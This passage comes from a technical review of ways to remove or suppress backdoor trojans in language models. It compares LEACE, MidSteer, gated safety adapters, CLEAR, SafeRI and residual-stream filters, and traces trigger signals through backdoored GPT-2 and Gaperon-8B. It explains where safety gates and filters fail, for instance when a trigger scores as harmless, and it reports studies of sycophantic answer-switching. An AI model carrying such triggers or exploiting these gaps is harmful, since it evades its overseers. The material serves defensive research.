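An owner who has examples with and without some property can calculate an edit directly, without gradient descent. The simplest method subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. The difference, scaled to unit length, gives a direction v, and the projection I − vvᵀ removes that direction from the activations.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this projection is a special case of LEACE, an earlier method for linear concept erasure. LEACE edits activations with an affine map, which multiplies them by a matrix and adds a constant. It uses the map that changes the activations least, in average squared distance, while leaving no covariance between the edited activations and the label. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.

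Let μ be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and c the vector of covariances between each activation number and the label. For a yes-or-no label, c points along the difference between the two group averages. When there is one such label and Σ has an inverse, the general solution that Gaintseva and colleagues state reduces to

**k(h) = cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)**

**LEACE(h) = h − k(h) c**

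k(h) is an estimate of how much of c the activation contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount. If the activations have zero mean, the same variance in every direction and no correlations, Σ is the identity matrix and the formula becomes the plain projection.

A two-dimensional example shows how Σ affects the projection. Suppose c points along (1, 1), the mean is zero, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. The plain projection subtracts (0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂) times (1, 1). LEACE subtracts (0.2h₁ + 0.8h₂) times (1, 1), because it weights each coordinate in inverse proportion to its variance. Both remove all covariance with the label, but the average squared change is 2.5 for the plain projection and 1.6 for LEACE.

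After LEACE, no linear predictor can predict the label from the activations with lower squared error than always guessing the average label. This guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. Removing the covariance between the activations and the label at one location makes the property harder for later layers to use, but does not prove that they cannot use it.

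MidSteer replaces one concept with another. If c₁ belongs to the concept to remove and c₂ to the one to put in its place, then for a single pair of concepts its formula reduces to

**MidSteer(h) = h + β k(h) (c₂ − c₁)**

with k(h) computed from c₁. The strength β is normally 1, and setting c₂ to zero then gives LEACE.

In one test, Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. On prompts likely to draw toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell by about a quarter, from 0.371 to 0.281, while the helpfulness score did not change. Plain steering at the same nominal strength left toxicity at 0.380 and badly damaged replies about unrelated concepts. MidSteer's best result used β = 5, five times the strength at which the formula is optimal, so the theory supports the choice of direction better than the size of the change. The result also shows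 that a linear edit can leave much of a behaviour in place even when the owner has named it and collected examples.

The covariances with the concepts were estimated from samples of 1,000, and Σ from 50,000. Only the covariances with the concepts need labels. An owner with clean text could compute μ and Σ but not c, because they would have no activations from an unknown trojan to label "trojan present".

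A computed edit to the attention output doesn't slow the model down, because it can be folded into the attention part's last weight matrix. Hernandez's filters at z could be folded in the same way, since they are affine and the next step is a matrix multiplication. A filter on the residual stream generally can't be, because h passes from block to block without being multiplied by a weight matrix. LARA adds two small matrix products per token and module, which Ekin and colleagues put at under 0.2% of their model's computation.

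### Gates

All the modules described so far act on every input. A gate is a learned score that sets how strongly a module acts on a particular input or token. It is meant to keep the module from changing ordinary text, so that the module can act more strongly on other text.

Ekin and colleagues used a simple version to keep seven LARA behaviours, including code, mathematics and medicine, in one model. A router with about 11,000 parameters gives each token a weight for each behaviour, and the model adds the weighted corrections together. The six fine-tuned behaviours kept 87% to 99% of the performance they had alone, measured by perplexity. The router works because the seven behaviours are known in advance and each has its own training text.

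Safety researchers use gates to decide when a model should be more cautious. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, leave the activations alone and change the final scores for the next token. A small side network reads the frozen model's activations and computes its own scores z′, which are then mixed with the model's scores z:

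**softmax(λz + (1 − λ)z′)**

A separate classifier sets λ based on the prompt. For a safe prompt, λ is 1 and the original model determines the output. For an unsafe prompt, λ is lower, and it was 0 in the main results.

Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. It scored 0.58 on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests on which lower scores are safer. Safety training with an ordinary LoRA lowered the score to 0.04, but a rating of the model's conversation fell from 7.07 to 6.37. The gated side network also reached 0.04, kept the rating at 6.89 and added less than 2% to the computation. The main comparison measures side effects as lost ability and does not report how often the models refused harmless requests.

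### One forward pass of CLEAR

*CLEAR* (2026) puts the gate on a LoRA update inside the model. The system handles a prompt in four steps:

1. The prompt runs through the frozen model with the safety update switched off. The system takes the activations at three middle and late layers and averages them, over the layers and over the prompt's tokens, into one vector.
2. The gate, a network with two layers, turns this vector into a score g between 0 and 1.
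3. The prompt runs through the model again with the update at strength g. Where a weight matrix W would have computed Wh, the layer now computes Wh + gΔWh. Here ΔW is the low-rank safety update. It applies to the query and value matrices of the attention part, which affect which earlier tokens a position draws on and what it takes from them.
4. The model writes its reply, using the same g in every layer and for every new token.

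The score sets the fraction of the safety update that is added, so a harmless prompt that scores 0.1 still gets a tenth of the update. The prompt gets exactly the original model only if its score is zero.

The gate was trained on 128,781 prompts labelled safe and 132,778 labelled unsafe. The safety update was trained only on the unsafe prompts, each paired with a reply that refuses or redirects the request. The table compares CLEAR with the untouched model, with fine-tuning of all the weights, and with a LoRA update that is always on. The first column of figures gives the share of harmful requests from HarmBench that succeeded. The second gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from XSTest that the model refused. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

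| Model | Method | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 32.25% | 2.8% | 75.06% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 2.00% | 10.8% | 66.34% |
| | LoRA, always on | 0.00% | 6.4% | 66.72% |
| | CLEAR | 0.50% | 4.8% | 73.46% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Original | 9.50% | 4.8% | 46.47% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.00% | 5.2% | 38.06% |
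| | LoRA, always on | 1.00% | 4.4% | 38.21% |
| | CLEAR | 0.00% | 9.6% | 41.62% |

On Llama, the gate keeps nearly all the safety gain, barely reduces mathematics performance, and increases refusals of harmless prompts less than the other two methods do. On Gemma, it preserves some of the mathematics performance but doubles over-refusal. The gated model refuses 24 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, compared with 12 for the original model and 11 for the always-on LoRA.

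How well a gate works depends on how clearly it separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. *CLEAR* also tested Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The average score for unsafe prompts was only 0.09 higher than for safe ones in the smallest model, and 0.24 higher in the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. The update ran at fairly similar average strengths on both groups of prompts. These models must therefore keep some of their ability because the update is mild, and not only because the gate closes.

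A prompt with a low score bypasses the safety update, and a prompt containing a trojan's trigger would probably score low. Hernandez's trigger "Alpha" is an ordinary word that need not resemble anything in a collection of harmful requests. The score must also be computed before the reply begins, when the text contains nothing harmful yet.

### Switching token by token

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to intervene while a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, is generating its reply. Before the model picks each token, a small linear classifier reads the last layer's activation and estimates the probability that the reply is about to turn unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, a safety LoRA switches on for the next eight tokens. Each later estimate above 0.8 restarts the count.

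The switch takes effect one token late. The model has already computed its scores for token 20 when the classifier has processed that token's activation, so the LoRA can change token 21 at the earliest. Without another alarm, the LoRA stays on until token 28, and the original model then resumes.

Ma and colleagues took unsafe replies, cut them just before the first clearly risky token, and added a short change of direction followed by a safe continuation. They trained the classifier to recognise the cut point and the LoRA to write what comes after it. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average over five safety tests rose from 86.56 to 88.88, while the average over three general tests slipped from 67.85 to 67.64. With the same LoRA always on, the safety average reached 89.41, but the general average fell to 60.44.

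Their XSTest figure combines 250 harmless prompts that the model should answer with 200 harmful ones that it should refuse, so it is not an over-refusal rate. It stayed at 90.50% with the gate and dropped to 81.33% with the LoRA always on. Since the other safety scores rose or held steady with the LoRA always on, the drop probably reflects refusals of harmless prompts. The gate also errs on harmless text, which triggered between 3.87% and 7.95% of its first activations on two of the safety tests.

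SafeRI did less well in two smaller tests. PAIR, an automated method for writing prompts that get past a model's refusals, succeeded about a quarter of the time after ten attempts with or without SafeRI, and the two rates differed by just over one percentage point. On 20 harmful examples, replies took 19% longer with SafeRI than with the original model.

CLEAR and SafeRI are related to the filter, but they run a low-rank update in parallel with existing weight matrices, so all the activations still travel along their original path. Their results show that a gate can reduce the side effects of a forceful module, but don't show that this would hold for a module in series, which discards information even when it is active only briefly.

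### Acting on a behaviour nobody has identified

The designs differ most in the examples they need.

| Design | What it changes | Examples it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank filter in series | Replaces the activation with a low-rank version | Clean text |
| LARA | Adds a low-rank correction to the stream | Text or preferences for the target task |
| ReFT | Overwrites r directions at chosen tokens | Prompts with the desired outputs |
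| LEACE and MidSteer | Subtract a direction or swap it for another | Activations labelled with and without the concept |
| Disentangled Safety Adapters | Mix two sets of next-token scores | Labelled prompts and preferred replies |
| CLEAR | Adds a weight update, scaled once per prompt | Labelled prompts and safe replies |
| SafeRI | Adds a weight update, switched during the reply | Replies cut where they turn unsafe |

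LEACE and MidSteer require labels, whereas an owner could train LARA or ReFT without them, by predicting the next word of clean text, as Hernandez did with the filter. But both would leave most of an unseen signal t in place. LARA adds to a stream that still contains t. ReFT deletes only r directions, and if clean text doesn't indicate which ones matter, t is unlikely to be among them. Eight directions chosen at random in a stream of 4,096 dimensions contain on average 0.2% of t's squared length. A filter of rank 300 in GPT-2 small drops more than half of all directions, so it is far more likely to affect a signal that was absent from its training data, but it is also more likely to harm the model's performance on ordinary text.

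One further design needs only ordinary prompts, and it appears in an appendix to *CLEAR* as a defence against attackers who tamper with the activations directly. The system collects activations from harmless prompts and finds their top 128 principal components. It then moves each new activation towards that subspace:

**h′ = p + γ(h − p), where p = μ + VVᵀ(h − μ)**

The columns of V are the 128 components, so p is what the best copying filter from the previous section would return. The filter keeps a fraction γ of everything outside the subspace. The gate's score for the prompt sets γ between 0.05 and 0.80. For a prompt with an average score, the formula gives about 0.66, so ordinary prompts lose about a third of everything outside the subspace, which covers only 128 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

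The test used 100 harmful prompts and added small disturbances at one of three depths, computed to make the model comply. Attacks succeeded 0% to 18.4% of the time with CLEAR and 31% to 54% with a LoRA that is always on. The experiment does not isolate the projection's contribution, since CLEAR's gated safety update was also active, and a disturbance added from outside may not resemble a trojan that the model learned in training.

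As built, this defence still relies on labels, because the gate that sets γ was trained on them. If the gate classifies a trigger as harmless, about two thirds of any signal outside the subspace gets through. An owner could drop the gate, weight all the clean prompts equally and fix γ at a low value. This would give a copying filter with adjustable strength, computed from clean text alone. The owner would have to choose γ by how much loss of performance on ordinary text is acceptable, since there is no followup to watch for.

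SafeRI offers a different kind of partial protection. Its classifier processes the reply as it is generated, so it could react to a trojan even if nobody knows the trigger, as long as the followup is harmful in a way its training examples cover. It might catch a planted hateful sentence, at least after the first token. It would probably not react to "A great silence lies wildly ahead", or to sample code with a subtle flaw.

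Of the designs compared here, only a low-rank filter in series and an ungated projection onto clean activations can act on a behaviour whose trigger and followup are both unknown. Neither is reliable if the trojan's signal lies along directions that clean text uses. Hernandez tested the low-rank filter against planted trojans, but the only evidence for the projection is indirect and comes from CLEAR's experiment.

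## Filtering the residual stream compared with filtering a single component

Hernandez claims that, within a block, filtering the residual stream removes trojans more often than filtering the attention or MLP part. One reason to expect this is the way a block adds up its outputs. Later editing and steering experiments only partly support this claim, but they changed known behaviours rather than unknown trojans.

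### What goes around a component filter

With a filter F on the attention output, a block turns the incoming vectors h into

**h' = h + F(a(h)) + m(h + F(a(h)))**

The first h on the right is outside F, so whatever the earlier blocks wrote to the stream reaches the next block unfiltered. The MLP also reads h directly, so it can respond to a trojan's signal in h and add to it. A filter on the MLP output misses even more, because both h and a(h) bypass it. A filter on the stream after the block returns F(h'), which is all the next block receives.

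Suppose the earlier blocks have written 4 units along the trojan direction t, this block's attention output adds 1 more, and the MLP adds none. A perfect filter on the attention output removes only the 1 unit attention added and leaves the other 4, while a perfect filter on the residual stream removes all 5.

Normalisation makes the component filter's effect slightly smaller still, because the next block rescales the whole vector before using it. If the rest of the stream is at right angles to t and has a length of 12, the whole vector has a length of 13, and the trojan's 5 units are 0.38 of that. After the component filter, the trojan's part is 4 units in a vector of length 12.6, or 0.32. The rescaled signal is therefore about 18% weaker, rather than 20%.

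This arithmetic shows how much of the signal a filter can reach, but not whether the followup appears. If the later layers need 4.5 units to produce the followup, removing 1 is enough. The split between h and a(h) could also be very different, because the stream at the last position may hold no trace of an earlier trigger until some attention head copies it there. If one attention part does all the copying, the earlier blocks have contributed 0 units and a filter on that part can remove the whole signal. If heads in several layers copy the signal, a filter in one of those layers removes only what that layer copied.

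A component filter could also cancel the signal that bypasses it. In the example, multiplying the t direction by −4 would turn the attention output's 1 unit into −4, which would cancel the 4 units that bypass the filter. But clean text contains no examples from which the filter could learn this factor, and zero ablation can't compensate in this way.

### Why the filter must act at every position

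A residual filter cuts every direct path from earlier blocks to later ones only if it acts at every token position. If it edits only chosen positions, as ReFT does, a signal at any other position goes through unchanged. An attention head in the next block can then copy that signal to one of the edited positions, bypassing the filter.

A filter that acts at every position, including those of newly generated tokens, closes this route. Attention heads below the filter can still read the unfiltered signal and copy it between positions, but the residual stream they write to then passes through the filter.

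Even if the filter deletes t at every position, later blocks may be able to rebuild it. For example, if a filter after layer 2 keeps the information that the word was "Alpha", a later block can recompute t from the word. How often this happens depends on the filter's depth.

### The price of covering every path

Useful information can bypass a component filter by the same path as a trojan. After layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the residual stream is the sum of 17 terms: the embedding, eight attention outputs and eight MLP outputs. A filter on layer 7's attention output directly changes only one of these terms. A filter on the residual stream changes their sum, so any information its bottleneck drops is lost from everything the model has computed so far.

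Suppose that the stream in the example also carries 40 units of useful information, 2 of them from this attention output, and that any filter loses 10% of the useful information passing through it. The component filter loses 0.2 useful units and the residual filter loses 4. The residual filter removes five times as much of the trojan's signal, but it also loses twenty times as much useful information.

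The component filter is more efficient here because the attention output carries 20% of the trojan's signal but only 5% of the useful information. Filtering a component removes more of the unwanted signal for the same loss of useful information whenever the component's share of the signal is larger than its share of the information. But the filter still fails if the remaining 4 units of signal are enough to produce the followup. An owner who doesn't know the trojan also can't measure either share.

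### Edits to known facts

The most detailed comparison of locations comes from knowledge editing, which changes a model's answer about a particular fact. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) collected activations from prompts for the old and new answers, kept their top principal components, and calculated an affine map from the old-answer activations to the new-answer ones. A separate detector gated the edit, applying the map only to prompts about the edited fact.

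The table compares four places to apply the map: the attention output, the MLP output, the stream halfway through a block (h + a(h)), and the residual stream. It gives the percentage of 120 edits from the CounterFact dataset that succeeded on the original prompt in GPT2-XL, a larger, 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small. All figures are for maps with 512 principal components.

| Layers edited | Attention output | MLP output | Stream after attention | Residual stream |
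|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 only | 0.8% | 0.8% | 63.3% | 60.8% |
| 0–16 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 0–25 | 18.3% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 18.3% |
| 15–40 | 98.3% | 3.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| 20–36 | 85.8% | 2.5% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| 22–47 | 89.2% | 4.2% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| 31–47 | 22.5% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The first row shows the setup closest to a single filter. Editing the attention output of layer 30 produced the new answer for 1 of 120 facts, no better than editing at layer 0. Editing the residual stream at layer 30 produced the new answer for 73 of them.

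The column for the stream after attention is even more informative, because this edit also works by changing the attention module's output. It chooses an output that brings the sum h + a(h) to its target, rather than moving a(h) towards its usual value for the new answer, so it compensates for whatever h carries past the attention module. At layer 30, this raised the number of successful edits from 1 to 76. This fits the bypass argument well, since the two edits differ mainly in whether they take h into account.

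Changing the attention output in many layers changes many of the terms that add up to the residual stream, and across layers 15–40 it worked as well as changing the stream itself. Across layers 31–47, it succeeded only 22.5% of the time, against 96.7% for the stream. Attention edits across layers 20–36, which is also 17 layers, succeeded 85.8% of the time, so the number of edited layers can't explain the drop. The drop is probably partly because attention edits from layer 31 onwards can't change what layers 0–30 have already written to the stream.

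Edits to the residual stream, by contrast, hardly build up from layer to layer. Editing the stream in all of layers 0–25 succeeded for 18.3% of facts, and editing it at layer 25 alone succeeded for 16.7%. Editing layers 22–47 gave the same results as editing layers 31–47 on all five of the paper's measures. This may be because each edit acts on everything that came before it, so the last edit largely determines the outcome.

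Results on LLaMA2-7B, a newer model with 32 layers, are less clear. In layers 13–31, attention edits succeeded on 94.2% of the same CounterFact facts and residual edits on 90.8%, a difference of four facts. In layers 15–27, residual edits did better, succeeding on 96.7% compared with 87.5% for attention edits. Editing the residual stream after attention succeeded on 99.2% in both ranges.

Cao and colleagues also tested 120 edits to facts about well-known people and things. With 512 components, residual edits succeeded more often than attention edits in every range of layers they tried, on both models. With 128 components on GPT2-XL, however, attention edits in layers 15–47 succeeded 73.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for residual edits. The advantage of editing the residual stream therefore depends partly on how many components the edit uses.

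These experiments inserted new answers, while a filter has to suppress a behaviour. The same paper also reports how much each component raised or lowered the probability of the old and new answers in models edited by existing methods. Attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to raising the probability of the new answer, but attention and MLP parts together suppressed the old one. If suppressing a trojan also involves many components, a filter on one of them is at a further disadvantage. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from measuring each component's contribution without changing the component to test its effect.

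The experiments also provide little evidence about the side effects of filtering the residual stream. On LLaMA2-7B, the score for leaving unrelated facts alone was 0.888 at all four places, even for MLP edits that almost never worked, probably because the detector kept the edits away from most unrelated prompts. Hernandez's filter has no detector and acts on all text.

### Steering a model that gives in to doubt

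Attention did better in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the form in which a model answers a factual question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer.

They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect from the activations whether the model was giving in to the user. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of each probe's direction to the activations at the same place. The table shows how often the model changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after the user challenged it, on questions from the TruthfulQA dataset.

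| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

On Llama, steering the heads halved the rate of wrong switches. Steering the residual stream lowered it by 7.5 percentage points, but steering the heads in a random direction lowered it by 9, so little of the residual stream result can be credited to the probe's direction. On Gemma, steering the heads helped only slightly. The percentages match a test set of 164 questions, which would mean 31 wrong switches out of 90 with steered heads and 35 out of 86 without steering. The Llama result is therefore much stronger evidence than the Gemma result.

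Steering the heads also had a steadier effect. In Gemma, the rate of wrong switches rose and fell fairly consistently with the steering strength between −10 and 10. Steering the residual stream or the MLP output gave uneven changes and often damaged the text. Steering more MLP layers did not help. At a fixed strength in Llama, going from one MLP layer to four lowered correct second answers from 41.5% to 36.0% and correct first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%.

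Filtering the residual stream did worse even though the stream contained the information needed to detect the behaviour. In Gemma, a probe on the stream at layer 15 recognised sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy. A direction that detects a behaviour almost perfectly can therefore still be a poor way to control it.

Genadi and colleagues suggest that the heads work better because they carry information between tokens. They compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. The first group attended mainly to the end of the conversation, where the user expresses doubt and the model begins to apologise. In terms of the bypass argument, the unwanted signal would reach the answer mostly through a few heads, so little of it would go around them. But adding a vector to a head's output doesn't change which tokens that head attends to, so the attention patterns alone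 don't prove the explanation.

The comparison also favours the heads because the researchers steered several heads together and searched over both their number and the strength, while they steered the residual stream mainly one layer at a time. Steering a small group of well-chosen heads worked better than steering a whole layer's residual stream, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from steering heads instead of the stream and how much came from choosing which heads to steer.

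### How strong an edit can be

A third study measured how much disturbance each location can tolerate. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) introduces STARS, a method for getting more varied answers from a model to the same prompt. STARS runs the prompt several times in parallel and, at every token, adds a different vector to each run's activations to make the runs diverge. The vectors are at right angles to one another and have no particular meaning.

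They compared two locations in Gemma-1.1-2B-it, a small chat model, on the task of writing tests for computer programs. The first is the attention result before its last matrix, the same hook point z where Hernandez placed the attention filters. The second is less certain, since the paper's text describes it as the MLP output but its table of results labels it the residual stream. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one of 20 generated tests runs. These are the results at a sampling temperature of 1.0:

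| Location | Strength C | Line coverage | Tests with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, before the last matrix | 0.1 | 10.03% | 86.48% |
| Attention, before the last matrix | 0.5 | 34.76% | 79.76% |
| MLP output or residual stream | 0.1 | 33.54% | 87.71% |
| MLP output or residual stream | 0.5 | 0.05% | 26.40% |

At the higher strength, the model steered through attention still wrote usable tests, while the model steered at the second location failed almost completely. The same happened at all four lower temperatures. At the lower strength, however, steering at the second location gave about three times as much coverage as steering through attention. Steering through attention therefore remained usable at a higher strength, but it also required a higher strength to have much effect.

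The strength setting explains some of this. STARS sets the length of each added vector to √C times the largest singular value of the matrix of all the runs' activations. With 20 runs of nearly identical activations, that value is about √20 times the length of one activation. The added vector is therefore about 1.4 times as long as the activation at C = 0.1, and about 3.2 times as long at C = 0.5. If the runs' activations were at right angles to one another, the figures would be 0.3 and 0.7.

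A disturbance three times as large as an attention output can overwhelm that output, but h still bypasses the disturbance. The same relative disturbance to the residual stream would overwhelm everything the model had computed. If the label in the table is right, the bypass argument therefore predicts the collapse. It also implies that equal values of C are not equally severe changes at the two locations.

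Zhu and colleagues suggest that later layers can compensate for a change in attention. This is useful for generating varied but coherent text, but it is a drawback when removing a trojan, because a model that recovers easily from a disturbed attention output may also recover the trojan's signal.

### Unknown signals and known behaviours

These results may disagree because the interventions have different purposes. Blocking an unknown signal requires covering every path it might take, so the residual stream is the better place to intervene. When a known behaviour depends on a few components, it is better to change only those components, because this leaves the rest of the computation alone.

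Adding a vector to a component's output can also cancel more than filtering that output can remove. A filter that only deletes can take out no more than what passes through it, but anything a component adds to the stream is available to all later layers. In the earlier example, someone who knows t can add −5t to the attention output, which cancels both the attention part's own 1 unit and the 4 units that go around it.

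In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) train low-rank updates to the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention layer. They chose attention partly because the effects can spread through the residual connections, MLPs and later attention layers. They train on preferred and rejected answers for named concepts, so the target behaviour is known.

Editing a single component can fail even when the target behaviour is known. Cao and colleagues knew which fact they wanted to change, but their edit to a single attention output failed almost every time. It succeeded much more often when they calculated the output needed to bring the whole sum to its target. A component edit therefore needs the behaviour to run mostly through that component, or it must compensate for the other components. Sycophancy may meet the first condition, and the edit to the stream after attention meets the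 second. A filter trained on clean text can't be relied on to meet either.

None of these studies tests this explanation directly. The knowledge edits, the sycophancy steering and STARS each targeted a different kind of behaviour, and none compared a known signal with an unknown one. Hernandez tested unknown trojans at several hook points, but only with filters trained on clean text and with zero ablation, and did not compare these with an edit based on a known direction.

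A direct test would plant one trojan in one model and compare filtering with subtraction at two locations, an attention output and the residual stream after the same block. The researcher would train a filter at each location on clean text, then use the known trigger to calculate the trojan's direction and subtract it at each location, strongly enough to cancel the whole signal. If the explanation is right, filtering should work clearly better on the residual stream, while subtraction should work little or no better there. Both comparisons would have to hold the damage to ordinary text equal, since a residual filter can always suppress the trojan more by doing more damage.

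## How a trigger's signal travels through the layers

A filter on the residual stream can act only on what the stream contains at that depth. If the filter is placed too early, the model may not yet have detected the trigger, and later layers may still detect it from what the filter lets through. The signal may already have become an ordinary prediction if the filter is placed too late. Four studies traced planted trojans through models with 338,000 to 24 billion parameters. Their findings differ on which parts matter most, partly because they measured different stages of the process.

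### Replacing a module with a few directions

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, planted trojans by fine-tuning GPT-2 models on data with 3% poisoned samples. Their most detailed results come from toy models with three layers. These models learned to continue positive words with positive words and negative words with negative words, but to switch to negative words after one particular positive word, the trigger. After a positive word and the trigger, the share of negative words among the ten most likely next tokens was 0.35 in one toy model and 0.23 in another that also learned neutral words.

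They looked for the responsible parts with mean ablation, which replaces a module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. In both toys, doing this to any one of the three MLPs brought the score to zero. Doing it to the attention part of layer 1 raised the score. (Lamparth and Reuel number layers from one, so their second layer is layer 1 here.)

Mean ablation shows that the trojan needs a module but not what the module contributes. To test that, they introduced principal component projection (PCP) ablation, which swaps a whole module for a very simple substitute:

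1. Run the model on inputs that include the trigger and record the module's outputs.
2. Subtract the mean, find the principal components and keep the first r of them, a₁ to aᵣ.
3. Remove the module and compute Ax from its input x instead, where **A = σ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + σᵣaᵣaᵣᵀ**.
4. Search for the values of σ₁ to σᵣ that make the model score like the original on the test inputs.

Only the σ values are adjustable. Each one sets how much of its direction the substitute adds to the stream for a given amount in the input. If we ignore normalisation, an MLP replaced in this way turns x into x + Ax. With a single direction and σ₁ = −1, this equals (I − a₁a₁ᵀ)x, the ideal filter that deletes one direction. The same substitute can therefore produce a trojan or remove one, depending on the direction and σ.

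In the toy model without neutral words, replacing the layer 0 MLP with a single direction kept the trigger's score at 0.35. Multiplying σ₁ by 0.8 lowered the score to 0.20, and multiplying it by 0.6 lowered it to zero. Negative words still led to negative words at every setting. But the replacement made the model's general predictions worse, raising its loss from 5.46 to 6.25. An untrained toy model starts at 7.97, so the replacement undid roughly a third of the improvement from training. Replacing the layer 2 MLP did not raise the loss.

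PCP ablation needs data that contains the trigger, though nobody has to know what the trigger is. Lamparth and Reuel used their own test inputs both to find the components and to tune σ. A model owner with only clean text could not do either step.

The larger model was GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Its trigger was the phrase "albert and james" and its followup was toxic text. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each output was toxic, and this probability averaged 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. The table gives the average with the trigger present after mean ablation of one part of the model.

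| Part replaced by its mean | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| MLP | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The layer 0 figures are weak evidence about the trojan because the model stopped writing coherent text. Among the other layers, the MLPs in layers 1, 2, 3 and 5 had the largest effects, and no module in layers 8 to 23 had a significant effect. Removing the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 together gave a score of 0.12, only slightly lower than removing the layer 2 MLP alone. Replacing that pair with rank-2 substitutes raised the score to 0.19 or lowered it to 0.07, depending on σ.

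The embeddings contribute too. When Lamparth and Reuel put rank-2 substitutes into a clean GPT-2 Medium, the trigger produced a toxicity score of 0.03. The score rose to 0.06 when they also replaced 40% of the trigger words' embedding weights with those of a swear word. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the early MLPs respond to something already present in the embeddings.

These results show only where the model creates the signal. They are evidence against filtering a single late attention or MLP output, but a filter on the whole stream after layer 15 would still receive what the early MLPs wrote.

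It is also uncertain how closely the trojan is tied to the early layers. Freezing one MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning cut the toxicity score from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.14, and freezing layer 15 or 21 worked at least as well as freezing layer 1. The late MLPs therefore matter when the model learns the trojan, even though the trojan barely depends on them after training. The trojan was also weak, scoring only 0.29 without freezing, which limits the conclusions we can draw from it.

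### From a Latin phrase to French

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces a much more reliable trojan, which the 32-layer model Gaperon-8B learned in pre-training. A trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) switches the model from English to French 98.9% of the time.

The researchers used activation patching, copying activations one location at a time from a run with the trigger into a run where noise replaced the trigger's embeddings. They measured the model's preference for French as the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, at the position where the model predicts the next word. A recovery of 100% means the copied activations restored the full preference.

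The trigger's information is initially spread across its nine tokens. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather it at the last token. Recovery from copying the residual stream at that position rises most steeply around layers 4 and 5. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%.

The heads seem to assemble each word separately and then combine the words. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five possible reorderings of its three words, and 69.8% of the time in the fifth, complete reversal. Scrambling its nine tokens across word boundaries mostly broke it, and the model favoured French on only 12% of those prompts.

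The measured start of this process depends on what replaces the trigger. Copying the last position's stream at layer 3 recovered 1% when noise replaced the trigger, but 47% when common English words did. Noise leaves nothing useful at the other trigger positions for later heads to read. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agree to within about three percentage points.

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last position, and no MLP adds to it. The attention output of layer 17 recovers 22% of the effect on average, but this varies a lot between prompts, and switching that output off did not reliably stop the trojan. The MLP in layer 31, the last layer, turns the signal into higher scores for French words and recovers about 62% of the effect.

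The researchers call the last trigger position a serial bottleneck. They replaced its stream with a corrupted version at one layer at a time. When the corruption used English words, this removed about 95% of the preference for French at every layer they tested. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions had almost no effect.

But those positions do matter in earlier layers. Blocking attention to the trigger tokens in only the last few layers had no effect, but the preference for French weakened as the blocked range extended back towards layer 17. A filter in the first half of the model would therefore have to act on the trigger's other positions as well as the last one. The measurements also cover only the first word after the trigger. Once the model has written some French, that text itself makes more French likely, as it would without a trigger.

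The signal is easy to reach at a bottleneck, but removing it there may not be safe, because the same vector also carries what the model needs to continue the prompt. Of ten outputs the researchers read after noise corruption, six were degenerate, with repeated characters or fragments of code. They did not measure how much removing the signal harms the model's ordinary French.

### Whether the signal looks like French

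The researchers also trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English activations. The probes recognised natural French at every layer. But after the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero in layers 17 to 26 and close to 1 at the last layer. Corrupting the trigger's signal in layers 17 to 26 stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present there even though the probes didn't read it as French.

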